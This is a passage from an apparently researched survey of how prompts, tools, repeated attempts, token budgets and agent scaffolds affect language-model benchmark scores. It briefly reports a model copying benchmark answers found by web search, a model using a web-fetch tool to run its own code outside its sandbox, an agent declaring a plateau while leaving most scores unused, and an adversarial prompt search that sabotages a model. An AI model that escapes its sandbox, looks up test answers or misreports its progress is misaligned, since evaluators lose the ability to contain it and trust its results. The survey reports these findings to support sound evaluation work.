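The instruction was unreliable even in 2023, when it helped GPT-3 and hurt the other two models. A worked example added 11 to 26 points that year. By 2025 neither had much effect on average, though the newest models were already so close to a perfect score that they had little room to improve. Another possible reason is that the newer models were already reasoning in writing without the instruction. Given only the question, GPT-4 wrote about two tokens, GPT-4o 300 and DeepSeek-R1 1,800.

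This makes the gain hard to define. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models with 24 versions of each prompt and measured the gain against two baselines. For the "requested" baseline, they asked the model for the final answer without working. For the "forced" baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

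The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, often did not follow the request to answer directly. It gave long answers 79% of the time on 398 competition mathematics problems. Asking it to reason step by step therefore added only 2.7 points over its score when asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points over its score when forced to. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues checked, the baseline did not prevent the model from reasoning.

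The smaller figure better reflects what an ordinary user gains by adding the instruction. The larger one is closer to the value of written reasoning itself, although starting a model's reply for it can also change its behaviour. The choice of figure affects which models appear to benefit. On the competition problems, Ariel and colleagues found that stronger models gained considerably more than weaker ones when compared with forced answers, but hardly any more when compared with requested answers. So a falling gain from chain-of-thought prompting does not mean that reasoning has become less useful to stronger models.

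The same problem affects few-shot prompting. Five examples that showed only questions and answers lowered average GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points when the researchers requested a direct answer, but raised it by 2.9 points when they forced one. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. Anyone who uses examples to show a model the right answer format could accidentally suppress its reasoning in the same way.

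*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) also separates the effect of the instruction from that of reasoning, using the American law school admission test. Telling reasoning models to reply with only the letter of the answer made no significant difference on 1,037 questions, since they could still think before replying. Turning off thinking, which the developers allowed for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowered scores by up to 8 points. Ariel and colleagues report that three leading developers no longer allow this for their current flagship models, so testers cannot easily measure how those models would perform without reasoning.

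### Expert personas and expert knowledge

A persona prompt tells the model that it is an expert. It gives no information about the task, so there is little reason to expect it to improve accuracy. Earlier tests found small effects on accuracy that varied from question to question, according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026).

Ku told eight reasoning models that they were LSAT instructors with perfect scores and gave them a method for working through each question. Together, these instructions made no significant overall difference on the 1,037 questions. Six of the models already scored above 93%, so they could not have improved much. The other two, both small models, started at 57% and 63%; one rose by 1.2 points and the other fell by 1.5, both within the noise.

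Personas change how answers read. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences in quality. The roles made answers seem more expert and better structured, but less readable and less direct. A human reviewer could mistake the apparent expertise and better structure for greater ability.

A persona can lower accuracy much more than it raises it. *Promptception* (2025) tested models on questions with images. Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a computer vision professor slightly reduced its accuracy, while telling it to act as a careless student reduced it by about 40%.

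Giving a model an expert's knowledge of how to do the task works better than giving it a worked example. McGinness and Baumgartner took a bottom-up procedure from automated theorem proving, and it raised the 2024 Claude model's score from 83% to 97.3%, compared with 85% for a worked example. The procedure itself may not explain the gain. GPT-4 reached 98.7% with another procedure, which works backwards from the question, but fewer than half of its correct answers followed the prescribed order. The longer prompt may have made the model more thorough.

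Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025), in *Humains-Junior*, gave models a routine for checking each claim against a supplied document before answering. On 100 questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 78% to 85.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 88.3% to 93.3%. The paper reports a larger gain of 11.8 points for GPT-4o, but this appears to compare its score on those 100 questions with a baseline from 500 questions. All three researchers work for the company that developed the routine, and 100 questions are too few to measure gains of this size precisely. The paper also reports a much larger gain for a small model, but that came from combining the routine with fine-tuning, and the routine alone had no significant effect on small models.

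Adding information to a prompt can improve results greatly when the task needs specialised knowledge. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for an unusual AMD processor. The programs used 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. Adding relevant passages from technical manuals to the prompt raised the average to 16.3%.

### Automatic prompt search

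The same paper's main subject is GEPA, an algorithm that uses a language model to improve prompts by trial and error. It needs a set of practice tasks, a way to score the results, and preferably some written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program. It works as follows:

1. Split the practice tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. Score a simple starting prompt on the selection set and put it in a pool.
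2. Choose a prompt from the pool. Only prompts that hold the best score on at least one selection task are eligible, and those that lead on more tasks have a higher chance.
3. Run it on a small batch of feedback tasks, and record the model's reasoning, any tool results, the scores and the feedback.
4. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
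5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Step 2 keeps the search from getting stuck. A prompt with a mediocre average score may contain an idea that helps with a few difficult tasks, and later revisions can build on that idea. On four benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues gained 12.4 points this way, compared with 6.1 when they always revised the prompt with the highest average.

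In one case, GEPA began with a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first search. The final prompt was about a page long. It included instructions to look for what the first search had missed, with the example that if the summary covers a small parish but the question asks about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

On held-out questions from six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9% and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2%. Qwen improved by 20 points on questions that require combining facts from several documents, but by under 2 on following precise instructions. The search took about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark, mostly to score candidate prompts. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen's weights with reinforcement learning for 24,000 runs. This training added only 3.7 points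 on average, though it did better than GEPA on AIME.

These gains are large partly because the starting prompts were basic. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) started from a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's tool calls, and GEPA added only 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures while making the prompt 4.5 times longer.

GEPA can still help a reasoning model. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), it raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 held-out competition mathematics problems, a normalised gain of 38%, after 445 scoring calls. A hand-written prompt added 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. But some of GEPA's gain came from telling the model which answer format the benchmark expected, such as exact values instead of decimals, which turned near-misses into correct answers without improving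 the mathematics. The result also comes from a single search, and another might have found a better or worse prompt.

Newer methods are more efficient. *AdaGEPA* (2026) changes how the algorithm allocates feedback. With half the budget, it found prompts that beat the original's by 7.7 points on new dialogues with familiar services and by 5.2 points on dialogues with services that were not in the search. Agentic context engineering applies a similar cycle of attempting, reflecting and editing to all the text that a model works from. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a successor that also revises the editing method. The successor reached a higher score on its training tasks with 4.8 times fewer runs.

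### Harmful prompts and prompts that don't transfer

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail while still containing everything the model needed. The resulting prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut the model's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended by copying the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of giving a number, so the score fell mainly because of how the model presented its answers.

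Ordinary changes in wording have smaller effects, which depend on how the tester counts success. In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. Removing an instruction about answer format reduced the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, but did not significantly change the share answered correctly most of the time. The instruction apparently made the models more consistent without increasing the number of questions they could usually answer.

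In a comparison of "please" with "I order you to", the choice of phrase changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, but these differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. A tester with only a few dangerous tasks cannot count on the differences cancelling out, and could reach the wrong conclusion because of a single phrase.

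Sensitivity to wording varies between benchmarks. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) tested 24 reasonable prompts and found that scores on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, typically varied by 4 to 5 points and sometimes by 11. On its own harder version of the test, they typically varied by about 2. For three open reasoning models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.9 points across prompts. A standard deviation is always smaller than the full range, so these smaller figures don't show that reasoning models are less sensitive to wording.

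A prompt that helps one model may not help another. Prompts that GEPA found using Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points when GEPA searched using GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Prompts transferred less well in other tests. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped optimised prompts among 11 models on a language-inference test, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. On chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found one prompt that improved all seven of the other models tested, but the prompt that most improved the model it was optimised for, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the other seven worse.

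A tester who reuses the previous model's best prompt may get a low score from a new model even if it is more capable. Running a new prompt search for each model avoids this, but a hand-written prompt is also worth trying. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), hand-written prompts beat a transferred GEPA prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks tested.

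## Tool access, repeated attempts and larger token budgets

However good the prompt is, a model without tools has to do all its work by writing text. Tools let other programs do some of it. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, tested twelve models on combinatorial puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In one condition the models could run Python code, including solvers, which are programs that search for a solution satisfying a list of constraints. A tool call works like this:

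1. The scaffold puts a description of each tool in the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the input it takes.
2. The model writes a request that names the Python tool and contains a program to run.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the program in a sandbox.
4. The scaffold adds the program's output, or its error message, to the text.
5. The model continues from the longer text. It can correct the program and run it again, or submit an answer.

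Pati and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of this per puzzle.

### What tools fix and what they leave

A code interpreter prevents arithmetic errors, and a search engine supplies facts missing from the model's weights, including those newer than its training data. A model that can run its own code can also test it.

Running the code seems to matter more than writing it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, tested two reasoning models on a problem with many successive steps. After a model had solved one step by running a program, it could still see the program and its output but could not run anything on the next step. Both models scored under 1%, and three chances to revise their answers did not help.

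*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) used placebo tools to test whether tools help because of the information they return or only because they are present. The models had to locate the relevant code in a software project, and all of them had plain text search. Real tools for exploring the code's structure improved results because of the information they returned. They raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 11.4% to 21.4%, but a 32-billion-parameter model's score only from 28.9% to 31.4%. A check for memorised test material flagged both models, so the larger one may have gained less partly because it already knew some of the code.

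A model with tools must still turn the problem into something a program can solve. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged whether a solution existed for 72.0% of MathConstraint puzzles, but gave a fully correct answer for only 18.5%. It often correctly said that a solution existed but could not produce one. With a solver, it gave a fully correct answer for 70.5%. With the same solver, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less than 2 percentage points, and its score on an easier set of puzzles fell from 82.7% to 71.8%.

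Search results can also mislead a model that would have done well from memory. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to estimate statistics about health, personality and pay. Web search made the estimates more accurate in only 39.8% of comparisons, and it more than doubled Claude Sonnet's median error. The test was small, and the models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have limited how well they could evaluate the search results.

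### Scores for the same model with and without tools

Developers often report both scores in a system card, the document they publish about a new model's abilities and safety. The table combines figures from two system cards with results from Pati and colleagues. The Claude models' tools on Humanity's Last Exam were web search and code execution.

| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (pp) |
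|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.5 |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 |
| MathConstraint | GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 14.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 34.9 |
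| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 52.0 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3.0 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models that did better without tools gained less from them. This is only partly because they had less room to improve, since the normalised gain also fell, from 18% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Fable 5.1. The GPT-5.5 figures, which R&D World (2026) took from OpenAI's launch materials, may come from a different set-up.

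Even the same developer can report different gains for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported a gain of 8.4 points, from 56.3% to 64.7%. The later card for Fable 5.1 gave the Opus 5 gain as 7.0 points. Anthropic had restricted the tool that fetches web pages in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference. The ArXivMath gains amount to only a few more correct answers, because the benchmark has just 49 problems. With four attempts at each problem, Mythos 5.1 gained five correct answers out of 196, and Opus 5 gained one.

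The MathConstraint gains averaged 28 points for the six closed-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and about 20 points for all twelve models. Sonnet gained the most, at 52 points, but Pati and colleagues ran it without extended thinking, so the solver partly replaced reasoning that the model could have done in text. They also kept only puzzles that at least one leading model had failed. On the easier set, Sonnet gained 14.6 points and GPT-5.5 gained 4.1.

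Tools make the most difference when the task requires exact output that a program can check. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Two models solved 2.6% and 1.3% of 230 problems without tools or a chance to revise, and 70.9% and 64.3% when they had tools and could revise. No single tool accounted for the improvement. For example, the models did not need a dedicated search engine for Lean's mathematics library as long as they could search its files directly.

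### When a model looks up the answers

Web search can let a model look up a benchmark's answers instead of reasoning them out. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of contamination. In the mildest, the URL of a search result reveals the benchmark's name or a question's number. In the second, the model finds the article on which the question was based. In the most serious, it finds a page with both the question and the answer.

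For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the test. It also has another Claude model read every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the tested model took it from such a site. Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating, but this correction covers only the cheating that the detector could recognise. A model can also still find the article a question is based on, which would be good research in ordinary use.

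A tool can give a model capabilities the tester did not intend. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model able to fetch any web address could send its own code through public websites and run it outside the sandbox. A restricted version of the tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

### Repeated attempts

Another way to raise performance is to let the model try again. Suppose it solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

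1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 10% and *n* is 20, the chance of failing every time is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The model therefore has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula works for a single task, but using a benchmark's average score as *p* overstates the benefit of retries. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half averages 50% no matter how many times it retries. On a reverse-engineering test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. The formula predicts 96% for four attempts.

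The 88% is also only the chance that at least one of the twenty answers is correct. Users get the full benefit if they can recognise a correct answer, for example by running each candidate program against tests or checking each proof in Lean. A user who can't tell which answers are correct and picks one at random still succeeds only 10% of the time.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) shows that the number of attempts allowed can change which system looks better. It gave a Kimi model four attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2026 mathematics contest, using the OpenCode scaffold. Without tools, the model was right on 116 of 120 attempts but failed one problem all four times. With tools, it was right on only 104 attempts but solved every problem at least once. Tools would therefore hurt a user who takes the first answer but might help one who can check four, although a difference of one problem could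 easily be chance.

When nobody can check the answers directly, one common way to choose among repeated attempts is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer. Voting can find a correct answer that comes up only 10% of the time if the wrong answers are all different. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, voting will usually choose that answer, and adding more attempts makes this mistake more likely.

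The alternative is a verifier, a program or model that judges each candidate. Its errors limit how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of incorrect ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, the verifier accepts about 10 correct and 9 incorrect answers per 100 attempts. Picking at random from the accepted answers in twenty attempts succeeds about 52% of the time, well below the 88% chance that at least one of the twenty is correct. Unlimited attempts would raise the success rate only to 53%.

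### How far larger token budgets help

Each retry starts from scratch, whereas an agent with a larger token budget can keep building on its earlier work. In 2024, METR found that its GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens. Current agents can benefit from much larger budgets. On ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program's source code from the compiled program and its documentation. When Anthropic ran Opus 5 for five successive sessions of up to a million tokens each, the share of hidden tests its code passed rose from 83% after the first session to 93% after the fifth.

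Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens, 200 times the point at which METR's agents levelled off. Both totals count text again each time the model rereads it. The agents, which included Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked on fourteen open-ended tasks such as writing faster code for graphics chips. All four were still finding better solutions at the largest budgets. But these tasks have no known best solution, so they leave more room for improvement than a test with right answers.

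To judge how well the agents used the extra tokens, Liu and colleagues compared them with independent retries. Suppose one person keeps the best of *n* attempts and another the best of *m*, all drawn from the same distribution. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the *n* + *m*, so the odds that the first person has it are *n* to *m*. Ten times as many attempts therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, which is a difference of 400 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

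Several agents at first gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing to work on a solution was better than starting again. At the largest budgets, all four agents were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase, on average across the tasks. On a task of packing shapes made of squares, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens between three sessions and kept the best result. This scored 264 points higher than one long session, which means it would win about 82% of comparisons with it, and 355 points higher than ten short sessions.

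The levelling-off point depends on the task, as McFadyen and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro also suggest. Performance can fall if the tester makes a model keep going. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that two 32-billion-parameter models did best on contest mathematics with about 12,000 tokens of thinking, and got worse beyond that. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made five agents work until they had used a set budget. Most improved at first, then levelled off or declined.

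Some declines reflect the benchmark's scoring rules. Opus 5's score on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, peaked at medium reasoning effort. At higher settings, the model made more unrequested changes, which the benchmark penalised. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered performance on most of the affected tasks.

Agents may also stop long before a large budget runs out. In one set of experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for a smaller model that composed poems, and a hidden judge scored the poems. The agent had to infer the judge's taste from a limited number of scores. As researchers raised the limit, the agent used more scores but a smaller share of those available. They then set the scaffold to prompt the agent to keep working each time it submitted. With 10,000 scores available, the agent still reported in 13 of 15 runs that it had reached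 a plateau or run out of ideas, and on average it left more than half of the scores unused in those runs. In one run, it declared its solution optimal after using about 3,400 scores.

When the agent had to use 95% of its scoring attempts, it mostly wasted them on retesting old instructions. Replacing the agent after each submission with a fresh copy that could read a summary of the work so far worked better. Combined with some advice on searching and a statement that near-perfect scores were possible, this roughly doubled the final result. A tester who only raises the number of attempts allowed could therefore mistake an agent's tendency to stop for the limit of its ability.

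### Comparing add-ons at equal budgets

When an add-on also increases token use, the tester should compare it with a plain agent that has the same total token budget. That budget has to include everything that verifiers and helper agents read and write. The plain agent should also be allowed to start again, because three sessions did better than one long session in the packing task at the same total budget.

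Anthropic's tests of agent teams lack this control. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, a team of ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The team cost more to run, so the gain might have come from the extra spending rather than the teamwork. The team also finished 5.9 times faster than a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens.

A comparison that holds one resource equal can still differ in another. In the poem experiments, scaffolds that regularly cleared the agent's context did better with the same 1,000 scores, but they used about 2.4 times as many tokens. The agent improved at about the same rate per token as it did without them, so the scaffolds helped mainly by keeping it working for longer.

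Setting the same budget also doesn't guarantee that a model will use the same amount of it in every scaffold. AutoformBench ran Opus 5 in two scaffolds with the same budget, and the model solved 218 of 341 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the benchmark's own scaffold. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code. In 18 of those, it took the same mathematical approach in both scaffolds but stopped before finishing the proof in the benchmark's own scaffold.

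Some gains do not require a larger token budget. On ARC-AGI-3, the Provider Adapter program raised Astra's score. It also used 49% fewer tokens in total than the program ARC Prize compared it with, across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both.

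## Agent scaffolds

An agent's scaffold determines how it spends its tokens. The best-known designs differ mainly in how they arrange planning, acting and checking.

### ReAct, planner-then-executor and Triframe

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced what is now a standard agent loop. The model writes a thought, which has no effect outside the text, and then an action, such as a search. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer. In the original question-answering version, the model could search for a Wikipedia page and read its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish.

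The thoughts help the model keep track of its plan and notice problems. In a household text game, an agent that wrote only actions did not notice that a sink contained no pepper shaker and kept trying actions that could not work. On two sets of factual questions, though, adding thoughts raised the score of Google's PaLM by only about 2 points. ReAct agents also tended to get stuck repeating the same thought and action. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, PaLM scored 27.4% with ReAct and 29.4% when it reasoned without searching. It scored highest, 35.1%, with a scaffold that ran ReAct first and, if there was no answer after seven steps, took a majority vote among 21 answers the model reasoned out from memory.

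*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that alternating thoughts with actions caused ReAct's better results in the household game. It found that success depended instead on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. PaLM had to learn the loop of thoughts and actions from examples in its prompt, whereas developers now train their models to use tools.

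A planner-then-executor scaffold separates deciding what to do from doing it. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) gives the example of an agent asked to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The planner writes two steps: go to the "Contributors" section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads the web page and turns the first step into a click on a particular link.

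The plan keeps the executor on task, but the planner writes it before seeing what the executor will find. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) therefore discusses having the planner revise the plan whenever execution fails. It argues that this handles errors better than ReAct, whose agents can easily keep retrying a failed tool call.

Triframe, a scaffold that METR originally developed for OpenAI's o1-preview, does more work before each action:

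1. An advisor suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several raters compare the proposals.
4. The scaffold runs the action with the highest rating and adds the result to the record.

Triframe uses the same model in every role, with different prompts. In effect, it applies repeated attempts and a verifier to each action instead of to the whole task. This could help most when mistakes, such as deleting a file, are hard to undo, but it multiplies the number of model calls and works only if the raters can recognise a good action.

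The two best-known commercial scaffolds are closer to ReAct. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helper agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Their prompts are much longer than those of METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

### METR's 2024 test of scaffolding and training

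In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much modest extra work could improve an agent. It used 195 fairly easy tasks from 12 families, which included repairing a faulty server, building a simple website and answering research questions. METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- The basic scaffold let the model run commands and Python code.
- The next used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools.
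- A third added tools for file editing, web browsing, viewing images and structured reasoning.
- The last had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a separate reward model chose one.

In the basic scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks after initial training alone, and on 30% in the version OpenAI released in June 2023. OpenAI's further training, which changed the weights, therefore added about 25 percentage points, comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's most complex scaffold.

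METR's own improvements to the scaffold raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, each with a margin of error of 6 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may also have come from fine-tuning rather than the scaffold's code, because the last scaffold used a reward model that METR had made by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The comparison probably favours training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4, and more work might have raised its 5%. METR also included some task families only after seeing another GPT-4 agent succeed on at least one task, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents in that range. On the other hand, METR tried only a limited set of techniques, and few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones. Dangerous tasks may have had easier improvements left to find, since OpenAI had presumably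 put more effort into ordinary tasks. METR concluded that it was hard to dramatically improve a model that already had competent agent training, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

METR now reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Some readers suspected that METR's figures were too low because it used its own general scaffolds, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had worked extensively on Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5's results in Codex and Triframe.

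METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates both time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as it lost. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither result rules out a modest advantage for either scaffold.

A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain why the commercial scaffolds did no better. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, and raising Claude Code's budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. METR also examined tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

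Other failures came from running these products with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report offering to do further work if the user wanted. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR thinks that further prompting against giving up early could moderately improve both commercial scaffolds. It also chose GPT-5 over GPT-5-Codex, which might have used Codex better.

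METR's comparison gave its own scaffolds a further advantage, because it tested each commercial scaffold against what was probably the better of METR's two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for that model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA tests general assistants on questions, many of which require browsing the web or reading files. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts per question in each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Starace registered the predictions and main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

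The scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-then-executor design, and one that Starace calls Planner-Actor-Rater. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner writes a short list of steps, an actor follows them and submits an answer, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. Starace modelled this scaffold on Triframe, but the rater in Starace's version judges finished answers instead of choosing between possible actions.

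The table gives accuracy on the harder questions. It excludes attempts affected by a software defect, described below. The last column compares only the two scaffolds that had the same tools.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner then executor | Largest gap (pp) | Gap with equal tools (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
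| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

Much of the headline result, Opus's 28-point gap, may come from the tools. Starace used an existing ReAct program without changes, which gave the model a web browser it had to operate step by step. The other two scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool, which used the model provider's own search service where possible. Opus did about equally well with both. Its gap therefore doesn't establish whether planning helped, or whether a search tool works better than a browser. Haiku's gap is better evidence that the design of the loop matters, because its score fell 26 points between two scaffolds with identical tools.

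The software defect also affects the size of the gap. Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise, and 314 attempts failed, all involving Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners. The gap for Opus is 28 points if those attempts are excluded and 14 if they count as wrong answers. Excluding them assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. That may be too generous, because the error concerned web addresses that had dropped out of the agent's context, which is more likely in long attempts at difficult questions. The true gap probably lies between the two figures.

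Starace had also planned to let the models reason before answering, but turned this off because the cost was unpredictable. With reasoning off, a scaffold that asks for a written plan may give the models a chance to think that reasoning models normally have anyway, so the results may overstate how much planning scaffolds help in ordinary use.

One registered prediction was that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Starace rejected it because Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between scaffolds on the harder questions. But the evidence against the prediction is weaker than the headline result suggests. With equal tools, the gap among the Claude models shrinks as predicted, from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Gemini fits the prediction less well, with a gap of 11 points.

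Contrary to another prediction, planning first did not help most on questions with attached documents, but there were only 16 such questions. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct, so planning could not have improved their scores on those.

Agents made fewer tool calls in the scaffolds with a planner. On the harder questions, they averaged 22.0 calls per attempt in ReAct, 8.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 in the planner-then-executor scaffold. The browser may account for some of the difference, since reading one page can take several calls. When a tool call failed partway through, agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. Starace suggests that a rater can catch the error, or that a written plan can still work after one failed step, but did not test either explanation.

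### Leaderboard evidence on cost

Gundlach and colleagues analysed existing results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks that include programming, web browsing and scientific work. HAL usually runs each model both in a scaffold built for the benchmark and in a generalist scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

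In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold cut would match roughly two years of progress. The hundredfold figure compares the lowest cost at which any model reached a given accuracy in each scaffold, so the two costs may come from different models. Most specialist scaffolds improved accuracy on average, but some did so only by using many more tokens.

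Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in accuracy scaffolds and models could each explain. A regression on only the benchmark and the cost of the run accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold to this regression improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model.

This does not show that scaffolds generally matter more than models. The regression controlled for cost, which probably absorbed some of the differences between models, since stronger models tend to cost more. Most of the comparisons also used HAL's generalist scaffold as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the other scaffolds would have looked much more impressive against a baseline without tools.

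### Why the studies disagree

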